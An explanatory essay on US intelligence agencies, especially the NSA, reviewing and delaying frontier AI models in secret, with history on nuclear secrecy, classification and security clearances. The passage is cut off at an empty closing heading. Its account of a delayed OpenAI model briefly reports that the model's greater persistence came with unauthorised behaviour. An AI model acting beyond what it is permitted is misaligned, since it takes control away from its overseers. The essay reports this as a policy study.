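# Intelligence Agencies as De Facto Governors of Frontier AI

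## What it would mean for intelligence agencies to govern AI

VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), for the news site Axios, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) secretly examines AI models before their release and sometimes delays them. The article did not name the delayed models or give reasons for the delays, so the public knows neither.

An intelligence agency is a government body that gathers and interprets information about foreign powers and other threats, mostly in secret. Other bodies ordinarily decide which products a company may release. A drug regulator, for example, publishes the standard that a medicine must meet, gives reasons when it refuses one, and can lose in court. An agency that works in secret may do none of this, yet its decision can have the same effect on the company and the product's potential users. This raises the question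 of who, if anyone, can make the agency justify its decision.

VandeHei's account is the only one so far. VandeHei links the scrutiny and the occasional slowing to the NSA, but writes that "the administration" rejected or pulled back several models. The NSA may have made those decisions, advised on them or had no part in them.

### What intelligence agencies do

The first task of intelligence agencies is to collect information that others want to keep secret, by intercepting messages, recruiting spies or photographing military bases from orbit. Analysts then turn this material into judgments for political leaders, such as how soon a rival will have a new weapon. Some agencies also carry out covert action, the American term for activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. Finally, agencies protect state secrets by hunting foreign spies and securing the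 ciphers and networks the government uses for its messages.

The US agencies that collect and analyse intelligence form the intelligence community, which the director of national intelligence (DNI) coordinates. The NSA belongs to both this community and the Defense Department. It specialises in intercepting signals, breaking codes and protecting classified systems. Tens of thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland.

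Intelligence analysts customarily inform decisions that other people make. An analyst might report, for example, that an AI model could help attackers break into a power grid. If an agency head then rules that the model therefore falls under a restriction, the agency is making the decision itself, and the customs developed for analysis do not obviously apply.

### Levels and compartments of secrecy

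Classification is the system by which a government marks information as secret and limits who may read it. In the United States, the executive branch writes most of the rules for its own secrecy. Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but presidents have more regularly used executive orders to settle who may classify information and at what level, who gets access to it, and how it later becomes public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

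Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, sets three classification levels based on how much harm to national security an official could reasonably expect if the information got out. Disclosure of Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage", disclosure of Secret information serious damage, and disclosure of Confidential information damage. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the harm.

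To read a classified file, a person needs a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information after a background check, and a "need to know" its contents for their work. For the most sensitive subjects, agencies add compartments, which are closed lists of named people, each attached to one source, method or programme. Somebody with a Top Secret clearance who is not on the list cannot read the file and may not know that it exists. Compartments limit the damage that one spy or careless official can do, but they can also prevent two government experts with identical clearances from discussing their work on the same AI model.

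The order bars officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law, an administrative error or an embarrassment. It also applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company's own test results therefore do not become classified merely because they are alarming, though the government's assessment of the same model can be classified from the start.

Enforcing the limits is harder, since the people best placed to notice a breach work inside the system. The agency that classified a piece of intelligence also has the authority to declassify it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Congress or the president makes the final decision under some procedures, but under another, which lets any US person request a document's release, the agency that produced the secret does. Overclassification, or marking more information secret than the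 rules justify, is a recognised problem within government. The Public Interest Declassification Board, the official advisory board on the subject, made assessing and addressing it a focus in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

### Why frontier AI interests these agencies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials are concerned partly because these models are good at finding flaws in software. In July 2026 the German broadcaster DW linked US officials' worries to flaws that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit. The same skill helps defenders repair flaws before anyone uses them.

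The NSA both breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones, and it is also a customer for AI models. Parts of the agency had been using Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, until they lost access in June 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026). An agency in this position could have reasons to restrict a model that have little to do with public safety, such as keeping a useful tool from others. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done so, but outsiders could not tell such a decision from a sound one if the reasons were secret.

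Code-breaking is even closer to the agency's work. Encryption, the mathematical scrambling of messages and data, protects both bank transfers and military orders. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, though they had not broken it. They reported this to the NSA and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

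Governments also want to know how far foreign laboratories have come and whether foreign spies are stealing from their own laboratories. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could take the American companies' work on encryption and build on it.

These interests are also the best argument for giving the NSA a role. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff both to red-team the top models (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses) and to handle a sudden failure of encryption. If that is right, a review without the NSA would be more open but less competent. This expertise is a good reason to have the agency test models, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone how to act on the results.

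### Accountability in three parts

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This meaning is narrower than that used by politicians, who apply the word to almost any good conduct, and an observer can check it against the facts. The actor is an official or an organisation, and the forum is whoever receives the account, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or, in some cases, a journalist. The actor must explain and justify a decision, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine or a forced resignation to a damaged reputation. Consequences need not follow every time, but if they are impossible, the actor is only supplying information.

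For Bovens, accountability requires an obligation to explain as well as an explanation, so he excludes accounts that an actor is free to give or withhold, along with propaganda. Publishing a document is not enough either, because a particular forum must examine it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later work, keeps the same three steps, and in both works the consequences may be good or bad for the actor.

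Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping under William I of England, who in 1085 required property holders to provide a count of their possessions. Subjects then accounted to their ruler, but in modern use authorities account to citizens. An AI company that opens an unreleased model to the NSA is accounting to an authority, as William's subjects did. This leaves open whether the NSA owes an account in turn, and to whom.

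When a company announces a delay and explains it, outsiders can question its reasons, whereas a secret review gives them no stated reason to question. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said publicly that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. Two months later Anthropic announced a six-week delay to strengthen safeguards against hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a further delay was possible if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Neither announcement amounts to accountability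 in Bovens's sense, because the companies chose what to tell. But a customer or a rival researcher could at least ask whether six weeks was enough, or whether persistence was the real problem.

Secrecy therefore weakens the explanation first, which in turn weakens the other two parts. It rarely eliminates the explanation entirely, because an intelligence agency may still have to explain itself to the president, an internal inspector or a congressional committee meeting behind closed doors, and any of these can ask hard questions. But the forum is smaller, and it may exclude the company whose model is at stake and independent scientists who could spot a bad test.

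The NSA's formal role shows how this can work. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers learn of the assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA uses a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order also gives no one a right that a court could enforce against the government. That provision is routine in executive orders, and a company could still sue on other grounds, but it would be disputing the result of a test it had never seen.

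Secrecy can mean that reviewers face consequences for only one kind of mistake. If a reviewer approves a dangerous model and attackers use it, the mistake is likely to become public, whereas a decision to hold back a harmless model stays in a classified file and the people who would have benefited never learn what they missed. Reviewers therefore have a reason to err toward holding models back. This is an inference from their incentives, and the record so far is too thin to show whether they behave that way.

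### A test for a "de facto governor"

"De facto" means in practice, whatever the law provides. The phrase is already used in the American debate. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's framework for reviewing models is "voluntary" in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, applies the same label to it. Executive Order 14409 rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. However, the legal text cannot show what happens in practice, and an accusation of licensing by "the administration" does not identify which part of the government holds the power.

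The working test proposed here is original to this account and has no legal standing. An intelligence agency is a de facto governor of frontier AI when it meets four conditions:

1. It sets the standard that a model must meet, or decides whether a particular model meets it.
2. It has access that others lack, either to unreleased models or to the secret evidence on which the judgement rests.
3. It can delay or stop a model in practice, whether by an order, by a request that a company does not feel free to refuse, or by advice that the White House always follows.
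4. Nobody outside the agency and its chain of command reviews its decisions with the evidence in hand and the power to change them.

Each condition excludes some cases. An agency that writes a benchmark and runs the tests, while others decide what to do with the scores, is a technical adviser. Wanting access to models is also not enough. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted to see "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Not every government delay counts either. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so the request alone does not show that an intelligence agency was involved.

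An agency is a de facto governor, rather than an ordinary regulator with secret files, if its decisions are not subject to outside review. A judge with a clearance who could read the benchmark and overturn the result would provide that review, but a committee of Congress that only hears about the decision afterwards would not.

Stopping power and outside review are also the hardest conditions to check. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may call a concession voluntary even if it was not, and outsiders cannot tell a secret review from no review. Litigation may reveal some of this. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the review framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Until such efforts succeed, outsiders will sometimes be unable to know whether a condition is met. Later sections assess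 the evidence from each episode against all four conditions.

### Companies at home and rivals abroad

The test concerns power over companies in the agency's own country. Intelligence agencies may also act against AI projects in other countries, by stealing their secrets, damaging their equipment or threatening to do so. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Discussions of "controlling AI" easily confuse the two powers, though they work through different means and under different law.

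An American company facing the NSA has lawyers, customers, access to the press and constitutional limits on what the government may do to it. It can refuse a request. A foreign laboratory facing sabotage has no standing with the agency attacking it, and the agency owes it no explanation. The laboratory's government can only protest, defend itself or retaliate. If anyone holds the agency to account, it will be people in its own government, namely the president who approved the operation and the few legislators who heard of it. For operations abroad, it is therefore useful to find out who had to approve them, who had to be told, and whether any of these people could have blocked them.

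The two powers can still rest on the same analysis. An estimate that a rival is months from a breakthrough could persuade a president to restrict access to an American model, for fear of theft, and to authorise sabotage of the rival's data centre. If the estimate is wrong, the company loses some sales and its users go without a better tool because of the restriction, but the sabotage could start a conflict.

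## The argument for secrecy, from nuclear fission in 1939 to AI

In 1939 and 1940 a few physicists tried to keep their findings about uranium from Nazi Germany. People give similar reasons today for keeping decisions about AI secret. Historians can now read the nuclear records and compare what the physicists hoped secrecy would achieve with what it actually achieved.

### How physicists began to withhold their papers

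In December 1938, German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron strikes it. If each fission released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it would start a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted colleagues outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the question. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

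By the end of March 1939 Szilard and a few friends had a workable scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British and American physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep the pact. His group also thought private copies would reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken news release had led them to believe that an American laboratory had already announced the key result. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany then warned their governments, and official research programmes followed.

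The next attempt at secrecy was more successful. In early 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but agreed when a senior colleague made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

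In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission that journals sent it before publication. Its members read the papers by post, released the harmless ones and limited the rest to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. The US government took no part. In April an admiral had told the scientists they could impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

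### What Flerov concluded from the missing papers

During the war, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, kept looking for foreign research on uranium. Articles had appeared regularly before the war, but now there were none. Flerov concluded that the work had become a military secret and that other countries were building a bomb, according to the Encyclopedia.com biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. He wrote to scientists and officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin.

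Flerov was right, and he had not needed a spy to find out. The American censorship was not even secret. A wartime item in TIME magazine reported "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications and added that *The Physical Review*, the main physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because it had too little new research it could print.

It is less certain that the letter changed anything. Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science, later called Flerov's letters essential to the Soviet decision to start a bomb programme. But the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen the one addressed to him, and a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb questions whether it would have been enough alone. Spies had supplied far more information. Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's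 Interview* (2018) that a secret British report judging a bomb feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it at first, partly because the German army was approaching and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after separate information about German research arrived.

The case therefore supports only the claim that secrecy can alert a rival to a project's existence. The missing papers could not have taught Flerov that graphite works. He could infer something from their absence only because he knew how many papers to expect, and a project that had been secret from the start would have left no such gap.

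### Information that is secret from its creation

After the war Congress put nuclear secrecy into law. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found the two too hard to separate, as Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*, and the final act covered nearly everything. It created a category called Restricted Data, which included "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material or using it for power.

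Such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it or measures it, even if no official has reviewed it and the government does not own it. Executive Order 13526 is narrower on both points. The stricter nuclear rule rests on the idea that a new discovery might be too dangerous to leave unprotected while officials consider it. Under this rule, a private researcher working alone can create a state secret. The US government last classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001, according to a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) review of Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*.

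A similar law for AI would make a company's test result secret as soon as an engineer obtained it. McMahon's difficulty would also be worse, because the research that makes a model better at repairing software also makes it better at attacking software.

### The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He said all of it came from unclassified sources. The government cited the Atomic Energy Act in asking a federal court to stop publication, arguing that even public facts could become dangerous when someone selected and combined them correctly.

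In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Warren accepted that nobody could build the bomb from the article alone, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought the article might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends. He reasoned that a wrongful ban would damage press freedom, which a later court could restore, whereas wrongful publication might contribute to a nuclear war. He also saw "no plausible reason" why citizens needed the technical details to argue about nuclear policy.

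The ban lasted about six months. A *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter, Joe Manning, spent a week in public libraries and published an article on thermonuclear weapons. In a June recording from MPR (1979), the editor of *The Progressive* explained that the court order prevented him from saying whether Manning had got it right. When the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, he replied in a classified opinion, which the defendants were not allowed to read. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* describes how the secret then came out. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. After a private citizen's letter also appeared in print, the government gave up, and Morland's article came out in November.

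When the department classified the physicists' letter, it in effect confirmed that the sources were worth reading, so the attempt at secrecy again revealed information. The case ended before an appeals court decided whether Warren was right.

Four arguments for secrecy appear both in these episodes and in the current debate on AI. They justify hiding different things, though people often group them together as "national security."

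### Protecting sources and methods

Agencies learn secrets by methods that stop working once the target discovers them. The British report probably reached Moscow through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union. If the Soviet government had told its physicists why it was suddenly interested in uranium, the news might have reached London and exposed him. So it consulted several scientists without mentioning the intelligence. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, was allowed to read the reports but not share them.

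An AI case could look much the same. Suppose an American agency learns from one intercepted call that a foreign laboratory has copied an American model. If the agency explained publicly how it knew, the laboratory would stop using that line, and the agency would lose all later intelligence from it. Tests are also methods that need protecting, because a developer who could read the questions in the NSA's classified hacking benchmark could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the label "covered frontier model".

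Only the agency knows what would expose a source, so it can stretch the argument to cover almost anything. This was a central worry of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, which reported in 1997. The commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know, and warned that too much secrecy leaves policymakers poorly informed and the government unaccountable. It also argued that officials would protect the important secrets better if they kept fewer. Its leading recommendation was to govern classification by law instead of by executive order. Twenty years later, a witness who had appeared before the commission told Congress, in testimony published by Unredacted, that most of what it recommended had never happened.

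An agency can often share a conclusion without revealing its source. For example, it can warn a company that somebody has copied the company's model without saying how it found out. This fails when very few people could have known the fact, because others can then guess the source from the conclusion.

Keeping the evidence to a few readers also makes mistakes harder to catch. Kurchatov's colleagues could partly make up for this. When the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, they checked all of it themselves, since the physics was the same in both countries. A judgment about a foreign laboratory's intentions is harder to check because no experiment can settle it.

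### Hiding what one side knows or fears

Germany's mistake about graphite is the best historical support for this argument. A rival who has made a mistake may not correct it as long as nobody points it out, and the stated reasons for a restriction can reveal the mistake as well as a scientific paper can. If the US government announced that it had held back a model because the model had found a way to break a common cipher with little computing power, foreign researchers would learn that such an attack exists, which is valuable even without the details. The New York Review of Books lists knowing that a bomb would work among the advantages of the Soviet bomb builders. Publishing a list of the weaknesses that worry an agency would also show rivals what to target.

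Officials' concern that China could build on American encryption research, which VandeHei reported in 2026, is partly an argument for secrecy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He retold the graphite story and warned that AI companies guarded their methods so poorly that key breakthroughs would leak to China within one to two years. That period ended in mid-2026, but outsiders can hardly check the forecast because a successful theft may leave no public trace.

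Flerov's inference shows the weakness of this argument. Secrecy works only if outsiders see no change, and they can see a great deal in AI. Customers notice when an expected model isn't released, and competitors notice when well-known researchers stop publishing. The encryption research and a dispute over whether to restrict it both became public in 2026. Some strategies even require openness, since a government cannot deter a rival with a threat the rival doesn't know about.

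Secrecy also keeps information from allies. French physicists who fled to England in 1940 had also committed themselves to heavy water, and the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely choice. Weart suggests that they could have taken a different approach if they had seen the withheld American figure. Szilard's plan had provided for sharing manuscripts with friendly laboratories, but such sharing is easy to neglect once secrecy becomes a habit.

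### Keeping dangerous findings from spreading

Here the knowledge itself is dangerous, whoever holds it. Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes is still a powerful argument for secrecy, because a government can release a withheld finding later but cannot recall a published one. The same reasoning applies to instructions for attacking a power grid and to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy.

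Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, adds that the race between developers may become closer if they share their source code, scientific advances, and possibly even what their systems can do. A developer with a small lead cannot adopt a safety measure that takes time or reduces performance without losing to a rival that skips it. Bostrom does not recommend general secrecy, though. He finds that openness about safety measures and goals looks beneficial, so his analysis does not support an agency that withholds ways to make a model safer. An early post on the subject from the Future of Life Institute also rejects both complete secrecy and complete openness, and points out that the choice does not lie on a single scale.

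The usual objection to secrecy is that others will make the same discovery. Before the German invasion in 1941, two Soviet physicists calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium. They worked from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain after wondering whether he should. Holloway thinks that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without spies, though more slowly. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how, after the war, physicists in Pennsylvania started from the official American account of the bomb and worked out some of what the censors had withheld. AI companies are in a similar position. If the three that VandeHei named could make progress towards code-breaking at about the same time, a fourth probably can too.

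Rediscovery limits how long secrecy lasts, but a delay can still be useful. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test. The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Security researchers commonly report a software flaw privately to give the maker time to fix it, then publish it after the repair. No such fix exists for the physics of a bomb, and replacing a widely used cipher could take years.

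Secrecy can also create dangers. The Army applied the need-to-know rule strictly in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. According to Quist, this rule caused a significant delay in at least one instance and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Errors can also go unnoticed in open science. Warren cited a basic oversight in the French group's published equations that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year, though outsiders at least had the chance to find it. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes how a secret organisation may earn a reputation from early successes, then keep its support because nobody sees its performance decline. The post treats secrecy as something to use rarely and briefly. Its argument is based on incentives rather than measured results, but it would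 apply equally to a body that judges AI models in secret.

### Avoiding panic

A true warning can do harm before any attacker acts. An intelligence agency might learn of a practical way to break the encryption that banks use. If it announced this at once, customers might rush to withdraw their money, and the rush could bring down a bank that nobody had attacked. A few weeks of silence would give engineers time to replace the cipher. The danger in this case comes from the public's reaction, so it would exist even if every foreign government already knew.

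This argument is easy to abuse, because officials who fear criticism can call it panic. Embarrassment alone does not justify classification. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Warren noted that the government had shown little danger beyond possible embarrassment. An agency that cites panic should therefore be able to say what people would do, what damage would follow and when the danger would pass.

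Silence also leaves people unable to protect themselves. A hospital that knows its encryption may fail can move its most sensitive records, even if it does not know how the attack works. If the secret leaks, the agency loses control of when the news comes out. The public learned about the encryption research from a reporter, and officials who step in after such a report have to explain both the danger and their silence.

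### Which AI decisions each argument covers

Warren thought citizens could debate nuclear weapons without technical details, but they can debate a restriction only if they know it exists. OpenAI explained its delay of GPT-6.1 Astra without publishing instructions for misuse, and a government could explain its restrictions on AI the same way.

| Reason for secrecy | What it can justify hiding | What it does not justify hiding |
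|---|---|---|
| Protecting sources and methods | The origin of a report; the questions in a hacking test | A conclusion that nobody could trace to its source; the existence of the test |
| Hiding what one side knows or fears | A weakness or line of research of which rivals have no sign | A delay that customers and rivals can already see |
| Keeping dangerous findings from spreading | Attack methods, sensitive code and model weights | Who restricted a model, and under what rule |
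| Avoiding panic | A warning, for the short time that a repair takes | The same warning after the repair, or one that people need to protect themselves |

Suppose the NSA's director determines that a model is a covered frontier model. The agency has good reason to hide the test questions and any attack that the model discovered. It has much less reason to hide that the director made a determination, or to withhold the result from the company. But a decision to sabotage a target abroad should stay secret at least until the operation is over, because the target could defend itself if it knew about the decision.

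None of the four arguments rules out review by an outsider whom the government trusts with the evidence. Such a reviewer could read the test questions without publishing them and overturn a bad result without causing a bank run. Protecting sources is a reason to have few reviewers, since each one could leak, but whoever chooses them would then have a lot of influence over the review.

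## Security clearances and who may take part in decisions, 1946 to 2026

In the United States, the executive branch uses security clearances to choose most of the people who may review its secrets. The practice grew out of the atomic bomb programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the FBI to investigate people's character, associations and loyalty before they saw Restricted Data. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower ordered similar checks across the government and required that a person's access be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", a test that agencies still use.

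### How agencies grant, limit and withdraw clearances

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own initiative. A government agency, or a company with a classified contract, must first establish that a job requires one. The applicant then fills in a questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about citizenship, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record (ClearanceJobs, *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions*). Investigators, most of whom work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers (Department of Energy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). Officials called adjudicators then assess the results against thirteen published guidelines to predict whether the applicant will protect secrets. The checks have often taken months, but *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that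 DCSA now uses AI to make many small decisions before a human looks at the case.

A favourable clearance decision only makes someone eligible for access to classified information, as the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) stresses. The official in charge of the material still decides whether that person needs to know it, and controls the access list for any compartment. The NSA could therefore deny a university researcher with a Top Secret clearance access to its hacking benchmark because the researcher's work does not require it, without suggesting that the researcher is untrustworthy.

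The DNI sets common standards for clearances, individual agencies make most of the decisions, and the president has authority over all of them. An agency that learns of a new arrest or a suspicious foreign contact can suspend a person's access at once. Under a 1995 executive order, it normally gives written reasons, allows a reply and offers an appeal to a panel appointed by the agency's own head before making the loss permanent. An agency can also exclude someone quietly, without having to give reasons, for example by letting a consultant's contract lapse.

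### The Oppenheimer hearing of 1954

J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a panel of cleared scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

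In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and the Atomic Energy Commission drew up charges. Most of them concerned his communist friends and relatives, whom officials had known about when they cleared him in the 1940s. The commission also charged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

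A three-member board heard the case in private for about four weeks in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, had a clearance and used classified files to question witnesses. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had none, so he could not read those files and sometimes had to leave the room. The FBI was listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who had served with Oppenheimer on the advisory committee, told the board that the proceeding was unnecessary because Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him".

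The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission agreed by four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to end. Its majority said it relied on his character and associations, not on his opinions about the bomb.

Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, and an adjudicator today would take that seriously. But officials had known about the lie for a decade and kept consulting him. They acted only after he had become an obstacle to a policy, and he never advised the government on secret matters again. The timing suggests that they wanted a public verdict as well as an end to his access.

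In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, annulled the commission's decision against Oppenheimer because the commission had broken its own rules in reaching it. Her order corrected the record 55 years after his death, too late for the government to get the advice it had gone without in the 1950s.

### How far *Egan* keeps the courts out

Thomas Egan lost his job at a US naval facility because the Navy denied him a security clearance over his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The court held that the board could review whether the Navy had followed the required procedure, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance. The court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, which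 "an outside nonexpert body" could not sensibly second-guess. It also said that nobody has a right to a clearance.

The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President's Security Clearance Authority Affirmed* argues that *Egan* settled a narrow dispute about one statute and that people often misread it as granting the president unchecked power. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, has nevertheless built a broad rule on it. Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out that rule in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). Courts will review the methods an agency used but not the merits of an individual decision, even when the person claims that the decision violated the Constitution. If investigators searched an applicant's home illegally, for example, a judge could rule on the search but not on whether the applicant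 deserved the clearance.

The appeals court said this holds "at least absent congressional action", so Congress could probably give judges a larger role by writing standards into law. Without such standards, an agency that follows the usual steps and gives a plausible security reason is unlikely to lose in court.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearances held by John Bolton, his former national security adviser, and 49 other former officials who had signed a letter in 2020 suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. A memorandum in March named 15 more people. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) records that they included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Letitia James, New York's attorney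 general. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials.

These numbers do not measure how many people lost access to secrets, because some of the former officials had no active clearance and former presidents receive briefings as a courtesy. But for people still working with classified material, losing a clearance could end a career. The New York Times reported that Gabbard's list included Vinh Nguyen, a leading government expert on AI and cryptology at the NSA, and that the agency's acting director had tried to keep him.

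Trump also targeted organisations. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to suspend clearances at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The company said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances. Krebs resigned within days. A similar order about Miles Taylor, another former official and critic, covered people at the University of Pennsylvania, where Taylor had taught. Cleared staff could therefore lose access because of a colleague's opinions, which gives employers a reason not to hire critics.

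The lawyers who sued did well in the lower courts. Mark Zaid, one of the 15 people named in March, represents whistleblowers and had held a clearance for more than two decades. The government did not deny that it had skipped the individual assessment it normally makes. In December 2025 Judge Ali ordered the government to stop applying the memorandum to Zaid. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali found that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid for his legal work, denied him due process and interfered with his clients' choice of lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* reports that four other judges struck down orders against the law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Those orders also threatened the firms' access to government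 buildings and their clients' government contracts.

Ali's ruling protects Zaid only from a revocation without process. According to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*, the government agreed in January 2026 to restore his clearance during the appeal but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke it again for new reasons. If they conducted a proper individual review next time, *Egan* would make the result very hard to challenge.

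At a hearing on 14 May 2026, the government's lawyer told the appeals court that judges could not review a president's revocation of a security clearance, even if the reason was the person's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. If the court accepts this argument, the distinction between merits and methods will offer no protection when the president personally orders the revocation.

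### Who in the AI field could be cleared

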